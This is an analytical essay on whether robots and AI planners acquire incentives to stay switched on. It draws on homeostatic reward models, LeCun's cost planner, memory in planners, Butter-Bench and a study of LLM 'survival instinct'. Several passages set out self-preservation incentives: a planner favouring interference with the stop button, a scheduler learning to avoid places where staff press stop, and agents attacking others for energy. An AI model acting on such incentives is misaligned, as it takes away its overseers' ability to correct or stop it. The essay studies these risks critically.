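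Robot vacuums use a battery meter instead. A simple version of their rule, with invented thresholds, is:

1. While cleaning, keep checking the charge.
2. If it falls below 15%, stop cleaning and follow the dock's infrared signal.
3. On the dock, charge to 80%.
4. Go back to any floor that is still dirty.

The gap between the two thresholds stops the vacuum from leaving the dock at 16% and turning back a minute later. If it uses 1% a minute, it cleans for 65 minutes at a time. If someone switches it off after half an hour, with the charge at 50%, no part of the rule applies. The program only compares the charge with a number and never predicts what being off would lead to, so the first incentive condition fails. The vacuum would also fail the devaluation test. If the dock's signal works but its charging contacts are broken, a vacuum following only this rule will still drive there and sit until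 its battery is flat.

In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed its Walker S2 humanoid replacing its own battery at a rack. Swapping a battery takes much more skill than docking with a charger, but the same kind of low-battery threshold can trigger it. A rule that calls for one fresh battery when the old one runs low gives the robot no reason to collect spares. But the ability to swap batteries removes a limit that owners might have relied on, because a malfunctioning robot that can't change its battery stops by itself within hours.

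### Reward for meeting a need

A docking routine covers only what its engineers foresaw. If somebody moves the dock into another room and shuts the door, a robot that learns from its needs might find another way to charge. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out a reward for this kind of learning. Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions, such as temperature or blood sugar, within narrow limits. They define a drive $D$ as the distance between an animal's internal state and its ideal state, or set point, and reward as any reduction in that distance:

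$$D(H_t)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^*-h_{i,t}|^{\,n}},\qquad r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1}).$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the current level of one need, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply the drive rises. This turns Hull's theory of drives into a reward that a learning algorithm can use to work out long sequences of behaviour.

In a simplified case, a robot has one need, and its drive is the squared distance between its current level and a set point of 100. The robot starts at level 60 and takes three meals of 20 units each. For comparison, the last column shows a reward that never falls.

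| Meal | Level before and after | Drive before and after | Reward for meeting the need | Fixed reward per meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60, 80 | 1,600, 400 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Second | 80, 100 | 400, 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Third | 100, 120 | 0, 400 | −400 | 400 |

The robot scores highest, with 1,600 points, if it stops after two meals. With the fixed reward, it would keep eating as long as there was food and have 40,000 points after 100 meals. A need with a set point therefore limits how much of a resource is worth gathering.

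Careless builders could weaken that limit. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating of food that tastes better than it nourishes by adding a constant bonus $T$ to the reward for each meal. With squared distance and meals of size $K$, this is equivalent to raising the set point by $T/2K$. A bonus of 600 would move the robot's set point from 100 to 115, so the third meal would earn 200 points instead of losing 400, though a fourth would still lose 600. A firm that rewarded its robots with a bonus for every visit to the charger would cause this sort of overcharging.

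### Why a satisfied robot may still avoid the switch

A need with a set point can still give a robot a reason to stay switched on, because the need returns after it is met. Suppose the robot's charge level falls by 20 a day and it can recharge every evening. The table gives total rewards over five days, without discounting.

| Level when someone reaches for the switch | Stays on and ends full | Switched off, and scoring stops | Switched off, and the falling level still counts |
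|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −10,000 |
| 60 | 1,600 | 0 | −8,400 |

If scoring stops at switch-off, a full robot loses nothing and a hungry one loses the 1,600 points it was about to earn. With a discount factor of 0.99 for each half-day, the full robot would score slightly better switched off, because each day it loses 400 points and regains them half a day later, when they are worth only 396. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, maximising this reward is the same as minimising deviations from the set point. But the proof compares only paths that end at the set point, so it doesn't cover a robot that is switched off before it gets there.

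If the falling level still counts, both robots have 10,000 points to lose, and a full battery makes no difference. The loss is capped, though, because the level can't fall below zero. A robot that earned a fixed 400 points a day would have more than 10,000 points to lose after 25 days, and the amount would keep growing.

The ceiling disappears if builders penalize the robot every day for its distance from the set point, instead of rewarding changes in that distance. An empty robot would then lose 10,000 points a day. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several definitions of homeostatic reward and found that the one based on changes in the drive performed best, so rewarding changes may be more effective as well as safer. Yoshida (2018) instead derived a reward from the aim of survival, and the agents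 learned to eat food and avoid poison. That kind of reward directly satisfies the second incentive condition if being switched off counts as failing to survive.

The fourth condition depends on what the robot has been able to learn. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a cue came before a dose of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and the simulated animal learned to warm itself as soon as the cue appeared, as rats do. A robot could likewise learn that a person walking towards the wall socket means a missed charge. In another simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time. It never went more than 40 units away in a million steps, because each step in the wrong direction brought a small penalty. A robot gets similar gradual warnings as its battery runs down, but not when somebody presses its stop button while the battery is full.

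*Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes a simulated agent whose internal variables run down over time, and which plans ahead by stocking up when resources are sparse. The set point limits how much the agent tries to keep inside itself, but a reserve outside it can still be useful when supply is uncertain.

### Whether needs make a machine more capable

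Some researchers expect needs to do more for a machine than keep its battery charged. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a neural network whose functioning depended on the images it classified. Handwritten digits from 0 to 4 could lower its learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the network, and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals the network could "ingest" the current digit or reject it. To choose, the program trained one simulated copy on recent images at the changed rate and another at the current rate, then kept the rate that gave higher accuracy.

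The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that every picture of a zero, for example, counted as a nine. They compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted randomly. Without swaps, the constant-rate network was slightly more accurate. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, its accuracy fell almost to chance, whereas the homeostatic network kept improving. However, the homeostatic network's learning rate tended to stay high for some time after the labels became stable again.

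The comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, a program that tries a higher and a lower rate on recent images and keeps the better one. This program would use the same measure of success but wouldn't have to wait for a digit that pushes the rate in the right direction. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their network with Adam, a standard training method that adapts the size of its steps. The result shows that an adjustable learning rate helps when the world changes quickly, but it gives little reason to think that vulnerability was responsible.

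Simulated bodies provide a more lifelike test. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) review a 2024 experiment in which simulated animals learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of keeping their internal states stable. They had to move to reach food, so nobody needed to reward walking. The review also reports a version that works on a real robot. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that a system driven by its bodily needs learned to forage, fight, collect water and build shelters in the game Crafter.

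These results show that needs can be enough for a machine to learn a range of skills. To show that it learns better from needs than from an ordinary reward, researchers would have to compare it with a second learner that has the same body and the same amount of practice but earns points for finding food or building shelters. In 2021, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues compared homeostatic rewards only with each other. Zack Dulberg and colleagues, whose study the 2025 review also discusses, compared ways of organising needs and found that giving each need its own sub-agent improved efficiency in complex environments.

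The two kinds of reward also differ less than the word "need" suggests. The 2025 review notes a mathematical link to reward shaping, a common engineering technique that rewards a learner for progress towards a goal as well as for reaching it. The learning algorithm processes a battery level like any other input and maximises drive reduction like any other reward.

Needs do have one practical advantage. A robot that waters ten plants an hour, runs for four hours on a charge and takes an hour to recharge can water 160 plants in 20 hours if it recharges and 40 if it doesn't. An ordinary reward for watering will therefore teach it to recharge, provided the reward horizon is long enough. If only the next hour counts, recharging means ten fewer plants watered and no reward. A robot rewarded for reducing its need for charge receives that reward as it charges, so an hour's horizon is enough. Builders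 who worry about the third incentive condition might therefore prefer a robot with a small, explicit need to one that has to learn the value of its battery by looking far ahead. A rule that sends the robot to its dock when the battery is low also gets it to recharge, without any reward.

Needs are also unlikely to explain all animal motivation. In comments eLife published with Keramati and Gutkin's paper, a reviewer objected that people and many animals do things that upset their internal balance, such as taking drugs. Keramati and Gutkin accept that their theory covers only rewards that correspond to a bodily need, and they leave out the reward of novelty. The monkeys that took puzzles apart without a food reward would need a separate explanation.

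### Robots that can be hurt

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, two of the researchers behind the digit experiment, had proposed in 2019 that engineers make robots more vulnerable. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes their plan. A robot made of soft material full of sensors could detect a cut in its "skin" and start a repair. It would combine such signals with what it sees and hears, and would need something like feelings to keep itself safe. Man and Damasio suspect that a robot concerned for its own survival would find creative solutions to problems its designers hadn't anticipated and discover its basic goals for itself.

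The sensors would be useful, because a robot that can feel a tear in its glove can put down the knife, and one that ignores damage will soon stop working. But a robot can respond to damage without its survival being at stake, since engineers can treat a cut as a fault to report. The claim about creative solutions would need a test like the one with the ring and the jar. Buyers would face a harder problem, because the goals a robot discovers for itself may not include the housework they want done.

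To address the safety worry, Man and Damasio propose giving robots two rules, "feel good" and "feel empathy". They expect a robot whose feelings depend on other people's to behave well. Science News called this perhaps "a bit optimistic". In 2022, Man and colleagues again discussed the risks of building robots for self-preservation and gave the same answer.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested the proposal with simulated agents. In one version an agent can observe its partner's internal state, and in the other the partner's state directly affects its own. Observing that its partner is hungry doesn't change an agent's reward. But if the partner's hunger worsens the agent's own state, feeding the partner reduces the agent's own drive.

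Even a working link of this kind wouldn't make a robot easy to switch off. A person who wants it off usually isn't in distress, and a robot that cares for a frail person might predict that switching it off would cause some. Hunger could also crowd out empathy. Keramati and Gutkin choose $n>m>1$ in their formula partly because a strong need then reduces the reward for meeting an unrelated one, as it does in animals. With $n=4$ and $m=3$, relieving a person's distress of 2 units earns the robot 2.52 points when it has no other need. If its battery is 4 units below the set point, the same act earns

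$$\sqrt[3]{4^4+2^4}-\sqrt[3]{4^4}\approx0.13.$$

The robot would be least considerate when it most wanted something. Builders could avoid this by adding up the needs separately, but the formula would then lose one of its animal-like features.

### Drives that the builder chooses

Yann LeCun also wants machines to have drives, but he wants people to choose those drives. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes his aim as the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans, and says current systems don't come close to it in planning or in understanding the physical world. His machine would use a world model to predict the results of possible actions, then search for a sequence that leads to a desired state. It would also have a form of curiosity, trying actions whose results it couldn't predict with confidence. He expects people to keep telling such systems what to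 work on.

He set out the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The machine chooses actions that keep the total predicted cost low, where the cost of a state $s$ is

$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s).$$

The $IC_i$ are intrinsic costs, which measure discomforts such as pain or hunger. Engineers set these costs in advance, and learning can't change them. The $TC_j$ come from a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs so that the planner doesn't have to simulate everything. A module called the configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ to suit the task. The machine proposes some actions, predicts their cost, adjusts them to lower that cost, carries out the first few and starts again.

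LeCun argues that builders can make such a machine safe by choosing its fixed terms, much as he told Russell in 2019 that they could add safeguards to an objective. For example, they could make it uncomfortable for the robot to swing a knife near a person. This has an advantage over copying or reward training because the planner checks each plan against the safeguard before the robot acts, even in a situation that no training example covered.

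The safeguard works only as well as the networks that supply its information. A fixed term for "a person is nearby" still depends on a trained vision system to recognise people. If another term rewards the robot for seeing happy faces, the easiest plan may be to make people smile at the camera. The critic could also learn the wrong lesson from its training, as the CoinRun agent did. Keeping a safeguard term fixed achieves little if the configurator can turn down its weight.

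Choosing the drives is also harder than it looks. LeCun's examples include a full energy supply and influence over the state of the world. The second resembles empowerment, and gives the machine the same incentive to stay switched on.

The planner compares outcomes, so the first incentive condition holds by design. A lot then depends on the penalty that builders assign to being off. For example, they might assign 4 points of discomfort to each hour of ordinary work and 10 points to an empty battery, in a robot that plans three hours ahead.

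| How builders score being off | Cost if switched off | Cost if it stays on | What the planner favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discomfort | 0 | 12 | Being switched off, perhaps by pressing the button itself |
| Like an empty battery | 30 | 12 | Staying on, unless interfering costs more than 18 |
| The same as staying on | 12 | 12 | Neither, so any cost for interfering is enough |

The last option is the best, but it requires the world model to estimate what would have happened to the robot if nobody had switched it off. A fixed penalty for interfering is simpler to build, but over a longer horizon the gain from interfering can outweigh it, as with the delivery robot. With the empty-battery scoring, a penalty of 20 is enough for a three-hour plan but not for a ten-hour one, in which staying on saves 60 points.

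## Planners and memory that carry a goal across many tasks

LeCun's machine would search for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. Many of today's robots have simpler planners, which are language models that take a task and a camera image and output a sensible next step. These planners can already keep a robot working on one job for 15 minutes, and builders would like them to remember things for months. If a household robot ever acquires a persistent goal, its planner is a likely place for it.

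### One instruction, from arrival to deletion

Such robots use a slower model to turn an instruction into subtasks and a faster policy to turn each subtask into movements. In *Hi Robot* (2025), the planner breaks a complicated request into commands as small as "grasp the cup", and a person can correct it while the robot works. Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example of packing a suitcase for a trip to London, where the planner has to make nearly every decision about what to pack.

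Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, describe a Physical Intelligence robot that also keeps written notes. Slightly simplified, they divide the work as

$$\pi(a,l',m'\mid o,m,g)\approx\pi_{\text{fast}}(a\mid o_{\text{recent}},l',g)\;\pi_{\text{slow}}(l',m'\mid o_{\text{now}},m,g),$$

where $g$ is the task goal in words, $m$ the notes so far, $m'$ the updated notes, $l'$ the next subtask and $a$ a short run of movements. Suppose the owner says "clear the table":

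1. A program stores the sentence as $g$.
2. The slow model reads $g$, the current images and the notes, then writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and new notes.
3. The fast policy reads the subtask, $g$ and the most recent images, and moves the arms.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the table is clear or somebody calls the robot off.
5. The program deletes $g$ and wipes the notes.

After step 5, neither model receives anything that mentions the table. The aim lasts only while the program keeps supplying the sentence, but it could persist in four other places.

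| Place | Example | Effect after the table is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Task queue | "Then mop the floor" | The next chore starts without a new request |
| Standing instruction | "Always keep the worktops clear" | The program adds it to every later task |
| Written memory | "The fridge still needs closing" | The next task starts with something left over |
| The planner's training | A tendency to finish whatever it starts | It affects every task, and nobody can simply read it |

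A robot can work all day through a queue of ten chores even if its planner sees only one at a time. Switching the robot off then reduces the planner's score by one chore at most. If the planner scores its plans by how much of the queue they complete, a shutdown can reduce the score by up to ten chores. Engineers can avoid this larger loss by keeping the queue in a separate program that gives the planner one chore at a time.

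### Fifteen minutes of memory

Four cameras that each take one image a second produce 3,600 images in 15 minutes, which is too many for a robot that has to react within a few hundred milliseconds. MEM (Multi-Scale Embodied Memory) therefore keeps only recent images, covering up to 54 seconds in the tests, and relies on the notes for everything earlier.

To teach the slow model to write notes, Torne and colleagues gave a language model the list of subtasks from each recording, with a mark for success or failure. They asked it to keep only the information that later steps would need. For example, the notes can record that three bowls are in the top right cabinet and leave out their colours.

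The researchers tested the robot on two long jobs, with ten trials for each job or recipe. In the first job, it fetched the ingredients and cookware for a recipe and closed the doors it had opened. They trained it on 42 recipes and tested it on five, in kitchens it had never seen. In the second, it cleaned a kitchen, including washing dishes with soap and wiping the worktops. The earlier model without memory struggled with both jobs, and removing either kind of memory made the new one worse. Without the images, the robot could get stuck wiping one surface because it couldn't tell how long it had been wiping. Without the notes, it lost track of recipe steps and open doors.

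MEM's summaries worked much better than a plain list of every past subtask. People in the training recordings usually pick up a bowl on the first attempt, so a list that repeats "pick up bowl" four times in a row is unlike anything in the training data. The summaries avoid this mismatch because they don't change until the robot has the bowl.

Leaving failures out of the notes could cause trouble when a person caused the failure. Suppose the owner takes a newspaper out of the robot's gripper because she hasn't finished reading it. If the model treats this as a failed attempt, it won't write it down, and once the images are gone the robot may come back for the newspaper. The robot would look stubborn because its notes left out the owner's refusal. Engineers could fix this by training the model to record what people have refused.

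Memory also helped the robot learn to try a different method after a failure. Torne and colleagues had it pick up chopsticks from a table of unfamiliar height and open fridges whose doors might swing either way. They trained it on recordings in which a failed attempt came before a correction. The version without memory tended to repeat the same mistake. Trying another method when one fails is agency in the thin sense, and here it required a short memory and some examples, though the goal still came from the instruction.

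MEM's notes mostly describe the past. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a similar robot whose notes also include details of the current and next subtasks, and reports that the robot skips fewer steps. Such notes contain part of a plan, so if a program failed to erase them, the planner would start its next job with an intention left over from the last one.

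Torne and colleagues leave memory that lasts for weeks or years to future work. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (September 2026) suggests this will be difficult. It tests whether models can build up a memory while acting and then use it for a later task, and it finds current models weak and uneven. They have trouble remembering visual details, tracking changes, recording what their own actions revealed and applying past experience to new cases. An external store of places, events and scenes improved the results.

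A long-term memory doesn't have to hold aims. If engineers store facts and intentions separately, a robot can remember for years where the mugs are but forget its intentions every evening. Storing the instruction separately from the notes also helps keep the goal stable. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that the goals of language models working unsupervised for long periods may gradually shift. In MEM, rewriting the notes can't alter the goal $g$, because the program stores it separately. If the goal were part of the notes, each rewrite could change it a little.

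### A standing instruction and a packet of butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested planners alone by connecting language models to a wheeled robot with a camera, a map and a tray but no arms, so a manipulation policy couldn't cause the failures. The job was to deliver butter in an office, and each model attempted each task five times. For comparison, three people who didn't know the building steered the same robot through a web page.

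| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in short legs | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
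| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Each task was attempted five times, so one success changes a score by 20 percentage points, and the researchers attributed Claude's 60% on the route task to luck. A Gemini model that Google had trained specifically for robots averaged only 27%. The models also date from 2025, so the scores don't show what current planners can do.

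On the waiting task, planners usually failed by dropping the goal too soon. Grok 4 reported that the butter had arrived and left for its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have picked the butter up. It would have waited longer if its goal had been for the recipient to be holding the butter. Planners of this kind needed to hold a task goal more reliably until the delivery was complete, which doesn't require keeping it afterward.

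The robot did have a persistent goal, though, from its standing instructions. Sharrock and colleagues cleared the model's context between tasks, but in their general prompt they told it to put itself "in the best possible position to be of assistance in the future" if it had nothing left to do.

Any manager might write this sentence, but it has no end date. A robot is better placed to help when its battery is charged and worse placed when it is switched off, so a planner that took the sentence literally and compared outcomes would meet the second and third incentive conditions. In the LessWrong discussion *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one participant accepts that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or a surrounding program supplies them. Here a prompt nearly supplied them by accident. "Wait by the dock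 until someone calls" would have been safer because it has a clear end.

### A flat battery

During early development, the robot's battery ran low while its charging dock was faulty. The model controlling it, Claude Sonnet 3.5, first reported the problem and suggested that someone check the dock. After many failed attempts to dock, it produced pages of melodrama, including a therapy session for the robot, a musical about docking and a line from the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

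This is poor evidence of a drive to recharge. The program sent the model the task "redock" again before every attempt, so the goal was supplied and maintained from outside the model. The printed log contains jokes about being stuck in a loop but no plan for getting power. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the episode in newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis with each failure. They also tested whether a low battery would make newer models misbehave. Some disclosed things they shouldn't have, but the researchers didn't make the same requests to a fully charged robot, so we can't tell whether the low battery had any effect.

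### Language models that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language model agents on a simulated grid where moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could eat, share, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

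In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In a second version, the researchers added a sentence saying the agent was a player in a simulation game. In another experiment, researchers told agents to fetch treasure, either along a safe path or through poison that, according to the prompt, would soon kill them.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, with "game" sentence | Obeyed on the safe path | Obeyed with poison in the way |
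|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives language models survival-oriented habits, and they call some of the behaviour a genuine survival instinct. They think GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" because it no longer took the threat seriously.

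The other explanation is role-play. The prompt gave each agent a parent, an age and a list of descendants, and asked it to describe its "thoughts and feelings". Text with these details is usually about living things, so a model that continues it plausibly will write about staying alive. Mentioning a game suggests a different kind of story. The results for GPT-4o fit both explanations. To separate them, researchers could keep the same numbers but remove the biological details, for instance by saying that an agent's turn ends when its counter reaches zero. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder words for the attack and saw similar behaviour, but they don't report removing the word "die".

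Comparing the columns supports role-play, or at least counts against a single stable drive. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half the trials, yet always walked into the poison when told to fetch treasure. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away its own scarce energy in 83% of trials but usually refused to enter the poison. Refusing may not show a drive to survive either. The agents that obeyed advanced fewer than seven squares on average, compared with about 13 or 14 on the safe path, so many may have died before reaching the treasure. An agent that expected to die on the way had a reason to refuse even if its only goal was to fetch the treasure.

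The samples also seem small, since every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami's remark that larger models are more aggressive is also weak, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. They also mention reports of AI systems resisting shutdown, but say that controlled studies were lacking.

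The most useful result for robot builders is that a single sentence in the prompt may greatly change what a planner says. Training can lead a planner to talk about survival even when no engineer asked for it, and the prompt can bring out or suppress that talk. Builders should therefore test a planner with the exact prompt it will use at work, including messages about a low battery.

### Bounded tasks

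Eric Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that lasting drives are optional however capable a system becomes. Like LeCun and Boudry, he contrasts natural selection with AI development, where developers don't score a system on its own persistence. He accepts that language models learn to imitate people who want to live and gain power, but he considers this a context-dependent habit that is easier to change than a drive that everything else depends on.

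He expects large jobs to be split up, as they are in companies, with some systems proposing plans, people choosing among them, other systems carrying out tasks with limited authority and resources, and others checking the results. Thinking Complete (2019), summarising his earlier work, explains that such services could together reach superhuman performance on a wide range of tasks without any one of them pursuing a goal extremely hard. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) compares this with evolution, which had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while people built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines.

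In existing two-level robots, roughly speaking, a planner gives a fast policy one subtask at a time, and the policy doesn't need to know about later tasks. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry sides with Drexler and says that AI systems will sit impassively forever if nobody asks them anything. That is true of a planner with an empty queue and no standing instructions, but a robot told to be useful in the future can act without a further request.

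Drexler accepts that training by reward, imitation, design choices and economic pressure can each produce self-preserving behaviour. He calls this "contingent agency" and thinks builders can deal with it because it has specific causes. But his account of selection is a little too reassuring when applied to robots, because ranking versions by how many chores they finish can spread a habit like hiding the remote control.

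### The pressure to let machines act

The independent writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition will push people towards systems that act for themselves. He compares them with "tool AIs", which only give answers and leave the acting to people. One of his reasons is speed. If people account for a share $h$ of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

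$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s},$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. When people take up half the time, even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the speed.

If a robot clears a kitchen in 30 subtasks of 30 seconds each, and its owner takes 10 seconds to approve each one, the job takes 20 minutes, including 5 minutes of approvals. A robot five times as fast would need 8 minutes with those approvals, but just over 3 if the owner approved the whole chore once. In a warehouse where 200 robots each pick 30 items an hour, taking 5 seconds to approve each pick would occupy more than eight people full time. Firms will stop approving every step as soon as they are willing to take the risk.

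Gwern's other reason is that acting improves learning, because a system that chooses its own data and experiments can learn more from less data. He adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by not acting, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. He concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes further, claiming that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.

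Much of this is compatible with Drexler's proposal, which also includes systems that carry out tasks. A kitchen robot that moves plates without asking is already an agent in Gwern's sense. Competition favours robots that do the 30 subtasks without consulting the owner. It favours giving them a goal that outlasts the chore only if that goal makes them more useful. Speed is no reason to think it would, since approving each chore takes 10 seconds. The robots that learned to make espresso or plug in cables became faster and more reliable with rewards that ended at each attempt, which also counts against the idea that effectiveness must bring lasting motives.

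The competition argument is stronger when nobody wants to assign the tasks either. Owners will get tired of asking for the same chores and will pay for a robot that notices what needs doing.

### How far ahead a robot has to look

Some chores need foresight. For example, at 4:20 a robot has to tidy for an hour and run a dishwasher, which takes 5 minutes to load and 90 to run, before guests arrive at 6:00. If it tidies first, the plates will be clean at 6:55. If it loads the dishwasher first, they will be clean at 5:55, and it can tidy while the machine runs. A planner that looks 100 minutes ahead can choose the right order, but so can a robot with the fixed rule "start machines before doing anything by hand". Neither needs a goal that extends past the guests' arrival.

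Noticing chores requires even less planning and memory. A robot can inspect the kitchen every evening and add "wash up" to its queue if it finds dirty plates, much as a robot vacuum returns to its dock when its charge falls below a threshold. The robot may repeat this inspection for years, but each job it creates can end the same evening.

In a warehouse, the software that assigns the work usually has the long horizon. A picking robot may have a two-minute task while the scheduler is set to maximize the number of orders shipped by midnight. If developers train the scheduler on daily totals and it has data on where stops happen, it could learn to send robots to aisles where staff rarely press the stop button. The scheduler would then meet all four incentive conditions, even though no robot planned beyond its current task. Splitting a job into bounded tasks therefore keeps the stop button effective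 only if engineers also check the scheduler.

A few household jobs depend on distant results, such as keeping a boiler in good order through the winter. A planner could write a maintenance schedule for the year ahead and then stop running. Drexler describes such plans as information rather than commitments. If the schedule included "keep the robot switched on at all times", the owner could delete that line before any robot acted on it.
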